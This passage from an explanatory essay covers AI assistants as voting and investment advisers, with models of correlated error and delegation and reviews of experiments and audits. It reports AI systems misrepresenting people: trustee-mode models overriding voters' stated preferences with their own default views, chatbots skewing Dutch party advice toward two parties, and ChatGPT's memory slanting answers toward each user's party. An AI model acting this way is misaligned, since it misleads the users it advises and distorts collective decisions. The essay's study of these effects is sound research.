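where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ measures how much noise their signals share, β is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. Losses in extreme events are multiplied by 1/(1−r). Without feedback, r is zero, and the common noise makes prices more volatile but does not multiply losses.

Meng and Chen estimate r at between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The estimate is shaky because they infer AI adoption of about 70% from how much large investors' holdings converged between 2013 and 2024, which could have had other causes, such as the growth of index funds. They also say AI adoption reduces market depth, the market's capacity to absorb orders without large price moves. But in their formula, each order moves the price less as correlated AI traders arrive, because market makers can partly predict those traders'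 orders. That would normally count as a deeper market.

### Votes with no correct answer

None of this applies directly to a vote on preferences, such as whether to spend more on parks. In such a vote, an assistant does harm by misreporting its users' wishes, and the direction of its errors matters more than their number.

Suppose a million people vote on the parks measure, and it would lose by 505,000 to 495,000 if they all decided for themselves. Now suppose 300,000 of them vote as the same assistant recommends. It judges the preferences of 98% of them correctly but mistakes the other 2%, who oppose the measure, for supporters. That moves 6,000 votes from No to Yes, which shifts the margin by 12,000, and the measure passes by 501,000 to 499,000.

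In general, the margin as a share of all votes shifts by 2sm, where s is the share of voters who follow the assistant and m is the share of those followers it misreads in one direction. With half as many followers, the shift in the example would be 6,000 votes and the measure would still fail. If the assistant made as many mistakes but was equally likely to err in either direction, the mistakes would nearly cancel, and the margin would typically move by a couple of hundred votes. The assistant represents 49 out of 50 users in the example perfectly, so most would have no complaint. Two percentage points is also small compared with the shifts that Fulay and colleagues measured when models voted as trustees.

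Personalisation does not fix this kind of error. An assistant with long notes on every user can still lean the same way whenever the notes leave a question open. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models this lean. Two people each use an AI representative that starts with a default view of what people in general want. The more a person reveals, the closer the representative gets to her real position, but revealing more takes effort. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person tries to keep the decision close to her own position without spending too much effort explaining it.

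In equilibrium no user reveals everything, so the default always has some influence. Its effect depends on the two users' positions. Suppose the default is 0 and each representative ends up halfway between the default and its user. If the users are at 6 and −6, the representatives choose 3 and −3, and the average is 0, the same as without representatives. If the users are at 6 and 4, the representatives choose 3 and 2, and the decision is 2.5 instead of 5. People who agree with each other but differ from the default therefore fare worst. They also put less effort into explaining their views, because each relies on the other to do it, whereas opponents reveal more to counter each other.

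Delegating can still be worthwhile in this model. The representatives never serve the pair's combined preferences better than direct participation does, but the effort they save outweighs the distortion when taking part takes a lot of effort and both people are close to the default. But the model has only two members. In an electorate of a million, one person's explanation would have almost no effect on the result, so by the same reasoning most people would explain very little and the default would have much more influence.

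Advice can also skew a preference vote when advisers compete, even if nobody misunderstands anyone else. In the model in *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), shareholders weigh profit and social goals differently. Advisory firms compete on price and on how they form their advice, and end up tailoring it to the average investor. The results can then differ from what fully informed shareholders would choose. An assistant that learnt each shareholder's goals could do better, which is perhaps the most promising use of personalisation in company voting.

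### Who still pays to find things out

In the cases so far, people had their own information but stopped using it. They may also stop collecting it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, 1980) explains why this matters for markets. Research costs money, and traders recover the cost by buying or selling before the price reflects what they know. If prices already reflected everything, research would earn nothing and traders would stop doing it, but then prices would have no information to reflect. So prices must stay just inaccurate enough to reward the people who do the research.

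AI assistants make research cheaper, and in this model cheaper research makes prices more informative. But all the informed traders in the model buy the same information, so the price can be at most as accurate as that information. If assistants all draw on the same filings and news feeds, prices may reflect those sources thoroughly but not what shoppers have noticed in their own towns. The missing information would then be worth more to anyone who had it, so some investors would presumably look for it.

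Voters get no such reward. A shareholder who studies a pay package and votes well does all the work but shares the benefit with every other owner. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) shows what happens when someone sells these voters advice. Its 2016 draft sets out the steps and a worked example.

In the model, each shareholder owns one share, and a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. An adviser first sets a fee for its recommendation. Each shareholder then decides whether to buy the recommendation, pay for her own research, do both or do neither. They all then vote, and the majority decides. The adviser has no conflict of interest, and every shareholder wants to increase the company's value.

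A vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly, so a rational shareholder values information by how much it would help her in that case. Suppose research and advice cost the same, and everyone else either follows the adviser or votes blindly. She then can't tell from an even split whether the adviser is right, so she buys the advice if it is even slightly more accurate than her own research would be. She does this however many others have already bought it, although the group would gain more from a new source of information than from another vote based on the same advice.

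The worked example has 35 shareholders. Research gives the right answer 65% of the time and costs each shareholder 1.5% of what they have at stake. Without an adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research and otherwise votes at random, and by the model's formulas the majority is right about 79% of the time. Suppose an adviser who is right 75% of the time then offers to sell advice. If the adviser charges more than 2.5% of the stake, nobody buys. Between about 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders buy the advice and fewer do research. Below about 1.6%, nobody does research.

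Malenko and Malenko prove that whenever advice replaces some research but not all of it, decisions get worse. When it replaces all research, decisions improve only if the adviser is accurate enough. In this example, an adviser who sets the most profitable fee has to be right more than 92% of the time for the company to benefit. If research cost half as much, even a perfect adviser would make decisions worse, because the adviser would earn the most by selling to only a few shareholders at a high price, and the rest would go on voting at random.

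Fees mostly do not ration AI assistants' advice in this way, since many assistants are free or cost the same however many questions a user asks. A different result in the 2016 draft is therefore more relevant. If the adviser is more accurate than the shareholders' unaided majority, which is right 79% of the time in the example, the best fee is as close to zero as possible. If it is less accurate, the best fee is high enough that nobody buys the advice. The jury example also compared the adviser with the unaided group. A free assistant that is right 75% of the time therefore harms the company, even though it is more accurate than any single shareholder in the example.

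In the model, if research is so expensive that nobody would do any, advice can't crowd it out, and any informative adviser helps. The bookkeeper was never going to study executive pay for the sake of sixty shares, so the company loses nothing when she asks an assistant. But when a pension fund with its own analysts does the same, the company may lose the research those analysts would have done.

Publishing the adviser's accuracy can make some decisions worse. Suppose its advice is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, on half of all proposals and 70% of the time on the rest. Shareholders who know this but can't tell which proposals are which treat all the advice as 60% accurate and mostly keep doing their own research. If they are told which proposals get the 70% advice, they stop researching those proposals, and decisions on them get worse.

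These results depend on shareholders thinking carefully about even splits, which few people do. Real users might stop doing their own research sooner than the model predicts because asking an assistant is easy, or they might continue out of interest or a sense of duty.

### When everyone uses the same ranking

Investors often choose from a list rather than between yes and no, and there too a more accurate shared tool can leave everyone worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

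If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose has to take the second name on the list, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. Its own recruiters would rank the candidates independently and might put first someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms will choose to use, even though both would do better on average if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival ranks less accurately. The result does not depend on a sudden shock or an unusual failure of the algorithm.

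The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less than if both firms had used recruiters. In another with three firms, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and under another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk, but it does not settle whether the same is true of other kinds of market.

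Trading resembles hiring in that only one investor can be first to buy an underpriced stock. If assistants rank a thousand small companies in the same order, the first buyers push up the price of the top-ranked stocks, later buyers overpay or move down the same list, and a good company that the ranking missed gets no buyers. Voters in a yes-or-no vote don't compete in this way, so the jury theorem is the better guide to voting.

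### Delegation that piles up

The problem in the jury example can also arise under liquid democracy, with a person in the assistant's place, if everyone delegates her vote to the same, slightly better informed acquaintance. This difficulty underlies the theorem by Kahng and colleagues. A rule that uses only information about each voter and her acquaintances cannot take into account whether everyone else is choosing the same delegate. Allowing delegation can therefore do great harm in a case like this one, but forbidding it loses the gains in cases where the delegated votes would be spread across many people.

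The more hopeful result by Berinsky and colleagues assumes that delegation raises average accuracy and that no one collects a large share of the votes. A popular AI assistant could easily raise average accuracy while collecting a large share of the votes. Its users would get no warning, because each sees only a private conversation and can't tell how many others have had the same one.

Delegation can also fail on votes about preferences, even when the delegate has perfect information and good intentions. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by systems such as the Cardano blockchain's Project Catalyst, where members routinely face more than a thousand proposals in a funding round and have opinions on only a few. In the paper's model, a proxy announces how it will vote on every proposal, and voters delegate to it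 if they agree with it on enough of the proposals they have opinions about. The proposal with the most approvals wins.

The proof uses an example with a hundred voters and one project that would please all of them, but that none has read about. There are also a hundred small projects, and each voter has studied just two. The voters come in pairs who have studied the same two projects. Both members like one and they disagree about the other. If voters delegate only to a proxy that agrees with them on more than half of the projects they know, it must match them on both, so it can attract only one member of each pair. Suppose a proxy attracts one member of every pair and also backs the project that everyone would like. That project gets the proxy's fifty votes. But the proxy must also back the small project that each pair likes, and each of these gets the same fifty votes plus one from the member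 who did not delegate. Each therefore beats the project that all hundred voters would like, even though only two voters want it. If voters accept agreement on half the proposals they know, two well-chosen proxies are always enough to elect the best proposal.

A personal AI assistant could avoid this trap. It does not need one public list of positions to attract a following, so it could vote for the unread project for each of the hundred users, provided it correctly predicted that they would like it.

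## Experiments with AI voters

Researchers can test how well a model predicts a person's vote by giving it a description of a real voter, asking it to fill in that voter's ballot, and comparing the result with the ballot the person cast. They can then count both sets of ballots and see whether the same options win. Models often predict individual ballots poorly, but some of the overall outcomes match surprisingly well.

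### Students in Zurich

In an early experiment, *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used ballots from a mock vote in which 180 university students chose online how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. They gave the same list and instructions to 180 copies of GPT-4 Turbo and 180 of LLaMA-2, both now long out of date.

The students' votes varied far more than the models' did. When voters could approve any number of projects, students chose between 2 and all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about five. GPT-4 also favoured transport projects, especially cycling, perhaps because the prompt described every voter simply as a university student.

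The researchers then added each student's survey answers about home district, favourite kind of project and attitude to cost. They scored each pair of ballots by dividing the number of projects on both by the number on either. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, which means it picked a little over two of a student's five projects. Two random ballots of five projects would average about 0.13, and LLaMA-2 scored 0.14 without the survey answers.

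The extra detail also caused a new error, in which GPT-4 voted for the student's own district and favourite category more often than the student had. Students gave only about half their votes to such projects, presumably because they also cared about the rest of the city. Knowing a user's own interests may therefore not be enough for an assistant to predict what she would support for other people.

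The ballot's format also affected the results. The students' collective rankings of projects under four voting methods had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the researchers reversed the list of projects, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with its original one. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up sharply. The agents still gave convincing reasons for their votes, and the shift was visible only in the totals. The order may also have influenced the students, but Yang and colleagues had no data on this.

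Raising GPT-4's randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.5 made its ballots less uniform, increasing the average difference between them from 0.44 to 0.67, but barely changed how well the overall ranking matched the students' (0.39 to 0.37). Because the added variation is random, it makes the ballots look more like those of a varied public without adding information about what any student knows or wants.

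### Fifty thousand personas

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with more than 50,000 AI personas modelled on real voters. Its 363 elections are repeated simulations of five real sets of votes. Three come from surveys of American voters in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The other two come from Aarau, a Swiss town that surveyed residents about five hypothetical projects and then let them vote on how to spend part of its budget in 2023. The researchers varied the model, the ballot format, the counting rule and the details given about each voter, which produced 21 American elections, 207 from the Aarau survey and 135 from the actual Aarau vote.

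The study tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. The main score measures whether the persona preferred the same option as the real voter in each pair of options.

| Vote | Options | People behind the personas | Average individual match |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | About 17,000 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% |

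The American result is less impressive than it looks because the prompts could include the voter's party and ideology, which predict most presidential votes on their own. The 5.7% may be no better than guessing. If a voter backed three of 33 projects and a stand-in picked three at random, the stand-in would reproduce about 9% of her pairwise preferences.

A conventional neural network trained on the voters' answers slightly outperformed the LLMs, which suggests that the answers were the main limit and that newer models might not do much better with the same information. Leaving out what voters had said about kinds of projects reduced the match most, by 18.1%, and leaving out their political interests reduced it least, by 3.5%.

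The personas were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. GPT-4o mini's choices were 74.3% consistent across formats, compared with 97.1% for people. The comparison is biased in people's favor because voters in the actual Aarau vote filled in only one ballot, on which they distributed points among projects, and the researchers derived the other formats from it.

Still, the simulated outcomes often resembled the real ones, especially under what Majumdar and colleagues call fair voting rules. The usual "greedy" rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau actually used, splits the budget equally among voters, and a project wins only if its supporters' shares can pay for it. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the simulated and real outcomes matched at an average of 69.9%,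 which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, and having more winners makes a high match score easier to reach. When the researchers counted the same number of winners under both rules, the advantage of equal shares fell to 22.8%.

Cheap projects also explain much of the robustness, because they need so few supporters that they win with almost any set of voters. When 80% of Aarau's voters were missing and nobody replaced them, 84% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. Under a rule this stable, many errors by AI voters won't affect which projects win, but the absence of those voters would have little effect either.

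### Standing in for people who stay at home

The strongest result for AI voters concerns abstention. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters took part. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify voters who resembled typical abstainers because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. Deleting those voters' ballots changed some winners. The researchers then had AI personas vote in their place.

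In the clearest case, AI personas replaced 94 of 126 less engaged voters. Under the equal shares voting rule, this recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original outcome than replacing randomly chosen voters did. The advantage was about 40% when personas replaced people with weak digital skills and 25% when they replaced people with low trust. On average, proportional rules recovered 7.5% more than the greedy rule.

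A likely reason is that abstainers as a group want somewhat different things from everyone else, so their absence biases the result, and even a crude imitation of the group can counteract that bias. Random absences mostly add noise, which leaves less for the personas to correct. In Aarau, stand-ins for likely abstainers mainly restored projects that should have won, while stand-ins for random voters mainly removed projects that should have lost.

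However, this test included no actual abstainers. All 252 participants had voted and completed two surveys, so they were unusually engaged, even if some were less engaged than others. Actual abstainers might have different preferences, and an assistant would probably know less about them.

### How an outcome survives bad ballots

A simulated vote can produce the same outcome as the real one even when many of its ballots are wrong, because unrelated mistakes cancel out. Suppose 60% of a large electorate supports a measure, and AI stand-ins get each person's vote right only 55% of the time, for supporters and opponents alike. The simulated Yes vote is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%, so the measure still passes, although the stand-ins have misrepresented 45% of voters.

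Reproducing the outcome is therefore weak evidence that a simulation represents individuals well. The vote on the parks measure had the opposite problem, since the assistant was right about 98% of its users but changed the result because its few errors all favored the same side.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) shows the effect of a shared bias in data from Aarau, with people instead of AI as the delegates. In its simulations, only the half of respondents with the most expertise voted at first, and the accuracy of the outcome was 0.847. When everyone else delegated their votes to individual members of that half, accuracy fell to 0.825 under equal shares and dropped further under the greedy rule. The delegates were older and gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a boule project, which went unfunded in 98% and 90% of the runs, respectively. Equal shares therefore does not protect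 an outcome from every kind of bad representation, and delegates who share a bias can make it less accurate than if absent voters had no delegates at all.

### Agreeing with the winners

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and could read each proposal, forum discussions, the voting so far and market data. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter.

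The researchers also measured the agent's agreement with other voters in two ways. The token-weighted score is the share of voting power cast for the option the agent chose, and the head-count score is the share of voters who chose it. If one member with 70 tokens votes Yes and three members with 10 each vote No, an agent that votes Yes scores 70% by tokens and 25% by heads. Both scores averaged 91% across all proposals.

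Most of these votes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and about 99% or more in half of the votes. In the 156 proposals where the winner received no more than 60%, the agent picked it only 54.2% of the time. The agent's token-weighted score fell to 45% and its head-count score to 67%, so on divided questions its choices agreed more with voters counted equally than with the largest holders.

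The agent does not seem to have just copied the leading option, because it still picked the winner 91.7% of the time when the researchers withheld the discussion and the running tally. But agreement with winners does not measure how well an agent represents a member. An agent that always voted for the likely winner would score almost perfectly and misrepresent every member who disagreed. The human average of 76.6% is not a standard of competence either, because a member who votes for a losing option may prefer it.

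The agent also had no principal whose wishes it could get right or wrong. Its instructions were to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, which made it a trustee for the whole DAO. Capponi and colleagues also checked market reactions, but these don't show that its judgment was good. On two-option proposals to change something, which made up most of the sample, token prices rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent endorsed and 45.7% of those the DAOs made. The two sets of decisions were nearly identical, so the test could hardly have found a difference.

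### Which way a trustee's votes move

Errors that lean one way do the most damage to a vote on preferences, and the experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows where such a lean can come from. Besides the method with six five-year scores, they tried a simpler one, in which the model gave each option one score for the short term and one for the long term. They combined these as

U = αu(short) + (1−α)u(long),

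so here a low α favours the future. The shift towards the models' defaults is an average over both methods, and on contested questions those defaults were more often liberal than conservative.

The size of the shift varied by policy. On universal healthcare, average agreement with the default across the four models rose from about 65% under the mirror to 99% under the trustee. It rose from 72% to nearly 100% on a government pension for everyone over 65, and from 65% to 96% on eating less meat. With GPT-4o, nearly all of the hundred imaginary voters took the same side on five of the ten contested policies. Counting their votes on those five would have revealed little more than asking the model once, even though the voters had different biographies.

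There were exceptions. On whether race and gender should play a part in hiring and admissions, Claude Haiku's agreement with its default fell from 57% to 26%. Claude Sonnet moved slightly away from its default on the minimum wage, while the other three models moved strongly towards theirs. On tariffs, where the default matched the expert view, GPT-4o mini's agreement fell from 64% to 3%. Fulay and colleagues found that the model's answers depended on how they phrased the question, and suspect that it was too weak to estimate anyone's long-term interests.

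The effect also varied with income. Agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 54% to 76% for imaginary voters earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A trustee might justify such a change by arguing that the policies would benefit poorer voters. The experiment cannot test that argument, because the models produced both the biographies and the estimates of benefit.

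### How often models make the same mistake

The key factor on questions with a correct answer is how much the models' errors overlap. Li and Hai measured this with 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models judged 1,557 items: factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each item was either good or bad, and each model voted four times on whether to approve it.

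To estimate dependence between models, Li and Hai counted how often both models in each pair approved the same item. They counted good and bad items separately, because otherwise two accurate models would look dependent simply for both being right. They then calculated what correlation between the models' hidden scores would produce that count, given each model's approval rate.

Asking the same model again was almost useless, with a median correlation of 1.00. Openly available models from different families still had correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.59, the majority of an unlimited number of models would be right only about 86% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right close to 100% of the time, by the jury theorem.

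After accounting for model capability, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. Advice from three vendors' assistants may therefore be less independent than it appears.

They also tested how many approvals a committee should require. A strict threshold lets fewer bad items through but rejects more good ones, so the best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. They chose thresholds using half of the items, once assuming independent errors and once using the measured correlations. On the other half, simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale, compared with 52.50 for thresholds that assumed independence and 50.77 for those that allowed for correlation.

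Correlation changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases, though not always to a stricter one. Most of the improvement came from taking into account how harmful each of the two mistakes was. Unanimous approval is normally strong evidence that an item is good, but if models tend to wrongly approve the same bad items, it may only mean that they have all made the same mistake.

These figures come from models that judged the same text without any user's notes, so they may overstate the overlap between assistants that hold different information. But the pattern also appears in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions,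 at least one model answered correctly.

### Agents that deliberate

The experiments so far asked AI voters to choose from a fixed list. On the Habermolt website, agents also write the options. After submitting an opinion for its user, an agent can propose a statement for the whole group, and every agent ranks the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time, picks the winner. If someone adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider, and recalculates the result.

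Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine others on ten debates. In one alternative, a single model read all the opinions and wrote a statement. Two other models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how well each statement represented the agents' views and how useful it would be to a policymaker. Habermolt's statements were rated the most representative, but they were vague and scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Telling the single model to be specific raised its usefulness scores to 3.9 and 2.9.

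Low and colleagues conclude that making a statement more useful makes it less representative, since naming a deadline or an official gives someone a reason to object. That is plausible, but their judges differed sharply on how much representativeness the specific statements lost. When each judge compared these statements with a plain summary by the same model, GPT-5.4 mini chose the specific version in 26% of its consistent verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. The judges relied on the agents' profiles and opinions, and nobody asked the users whether the winning statement represented their views.

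Delegating this work may also weaken people's ability to check it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns of political deskilling, in which citizens stop trying to understand what they are voting on because they trust an agent to vote as they would. On Habermolt, users who catch a mistake can correct their agent's notes, but this changes only its future contributions. They would have to find and revise each old opinion themselves, and the more debates the agent has joined to save them work, the more opinions there are to find.

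## Audits of chatbots asked for voting advice

Voters who use chatbots ask about the candidates, and some ask whom to choose. Few tell a chatbot to fill in their ballot, as researchers did in most of the experiments with AI voters. Auditors ask chatbots the same questions that voters ask and study the answers. An audit can show what advice voters are likely to get, but not whether they follow it.

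### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports the lower figure, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. The survey found that 8% were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections, mostly about candidates or issues. The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites both figures and attributes the gap to how pollsters ask the question.

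Wording can easily make that much difference. Pew asked only about chatbots, one set of elections, and what people were doing at the time. More people say yes to broader questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. The figure could be higher if it included the AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a May survey, asked about future use instead, and 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates.

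Looking something up is also different from asking whom to vote for. In Verasight's poll, 63% of adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Correlated error depends most on how many people vote as a chatbot suggests, and they are presumably far fewer than those who ask it a question.

*Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, by de León, Votta and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the general election of October 2025. They were asked how likely they were to seek advice from an AI tool on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten thought it likely, 13% said maybe and 77% thought it unlikely. Willingness fell with age, from 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 to 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The researchers put one in ten at about 1.8 million people, but that seems to count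 children. A tenth of eligible voters would be about 1.3 million. The researchers also suspect that some people were embarrassed to admit they might ask, which would make the true share higher.

### The Dutch data protection authority's test

About a week before that election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against asking chatbots whom to vote for. It had compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, and summarised the results in a press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The voting aids, which do not use a language model, compare a voter's answers to about thirty questions with each party's positions and show which parties come closest.

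The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (from the French company Mistral). The authority gave them profiles of fictitious voters, each typical of one party's supporters, and asked which three parties fitted each voter best. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 profiles, but *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for fifteen parties.

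In over 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked first either the Party for Freedom (PVV), the far-right party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives their shares as 30% and 25%. If every party had the same number of profiles, an accurate adviser would have ranked one of these two first for two profiles in fifteen, or 13%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

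One chatbot ranked one of the two parties first more than 80% of the time. The other three averaged about 48%, assuming all four answered the same number of profiles. A voter's choice of chatbot therefore made a considerable difference, but even 48% is far above 13%. If voters had been spread across the four chatbots, the advice they received would still have leaned towards the same two parties.

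Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side of politics had received most of that side's recommendations. A language model produces likely text, so it may favour a prominent party for anyone on that party's side. The model may also fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues. Both favoured parties were forecast to win the most seats, which fits this explanation. JA21 fits less well, because the chatbots recommended this young right-wing party surprisingly often although it had received comparatively little media coverage.

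StemWijzer is also a single source of advice for many people, so a badly worded question could mislead thousands of them in the same direction. But unlike with a chatbot, outsiders can see how it reaches its results, so a party or a journalist has some chance of finding the mistake. Chatbots do have an advantage when voters don't understand the questions well enough to give their own views. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, said that people using a voting aid end up clicking at random on statements about unfamiliar concepts, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms.

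### What the advice could have done to the result

The election results were rather different from the chatbots' recommendations. According to the national election study by van Alebeek, Azrout and colleagues in *Veelstemmig*, the centrist party D66 and the PVV won 26 seats each, with D66 receiving slightly more votes. GroenLinks-PvdA lost many of its seats. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never ranked first, made one of the largest gains.

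A simple calculation shows how much the advice could have mattered. The Netherlands distributes its 150 seats almost exactly in proportion to votes, so 26 seats correspond to about 17.3% of the vote. Suppose a share s of voters follow a chatbot and would otherwise have voted like everyone else. If the chatbot recommends a party to a share r of them, and the party would have won a share v without it, the party's vote changes by

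s × (r − v).

If a tenth of voters follow the chatbots' advice, the PVV gains 0.1 × (30 − 17.3), or about 1.3 percentage points, which is worth two seats. The authority said only that D66 came first much less often than the two favourites. If D66's share of the recommendations was 5%, it loses about 1.2 points, also worth two seats. The PVV then beats D66 by 28 seats to 24 instead of tying. GroenLinks-PvdA had fewer than 26 seats, so it gains at least 0.8 points, or about one seat.

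These figures are probably too high. A tenth of Dutch citizens said they were likely to ask an AI tool, but some may not follow its advice. If one in ten of them did, the PVV would gain about a fifth of a seat. About 5% of all voters would have to follow the advice to move one whole seat. The calculation also assumes that real voters would get the same mix of recommendations as the test profiles, which gave supporters of tiny parties as much weight as supporters of large ones. The people who ask are younger than average, so they may vote differently from everyone else even without the advice.

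Nobody recorded how the chatbots' users voted. The election study reports that 40% of voters chose a party in the last few days or on election day, and that D66 did well among them. Chatbots therefore cannot have dominated late decisions, though they may have lost D66 some votes. Estimating how many people follow the advice, rather than guessing, would require experiments on whether chatbots change votes. Those experiments belong with the question of who can steer a delegate.

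### ChatGPT with and without its memory

The Dutch profiles were invented and had no chat history. Many real users have months of past conversations that ChatGPT can draw on when it answers. To find out whether this changes what voters read, the Algorithms+Elections Project ran its test in people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the American midterms, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

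Each user installed a browser extension that sent a set of political questions to ChatGPT, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. Others were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Each model received a user's four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones used memory.

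The researchers had to repeat questions because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. They measured how far answers with memory differed in slant from answers without it, then subtracted the usual difference between answers in the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

With memory, answers also moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, about the same as one answer in ten moving by one point. Some answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

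ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to the questions asking for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mostly from what an answer emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in ChatGPT's tone or sources, so a user would have had little chance of noticing the slant.

These are preliminary results from a small group of people willing to install the extension. The two judges might also make the same mistakes, since Li and Hai found that models from different companies often do. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some of the personalisation.

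If chatbots consistently slant their answers towards each user's own party, this should reduce correlated error across the electorate. Suppose a million ChatGPT users vote, 510,000 of them leaning Democratic and 490,000 leaning Republican, and a slanted answer wins over one in a hundred of those who lean the other way. If ChatGPT slants every answer towards the Democrats, 4,900 people switch and the Democratic margin grows from 20,000 votes to 29,800. The margin stays at 20,000 if ChatGPT slants each answer towards the user's own party, because nobody switches.

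The personalised answers still have a drawback, because some people might have changed their minds after reading a balanced one. If one in a hundred on each side would have done so, 5,100 Democrats and 4,900 Republicans now keep their original vote. These votes nearly cancel out, so the margin is only 400 votes larger than it would have been with balanced answers, but 10,000 people have missed a reason to reconsider.

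That matters more for questions with a correct answer. One question in the audit was how tariffs had affected the country, and a user who is wrong about this needs information that doesn't fit her view. If ChatGPT emphasises whatever suits her party, she may become more confident but no better informed. Errors would then become less similar across the electorate but more similar within each party. A shift of 0.1 points would also do little to offset any larger lean that all users share.

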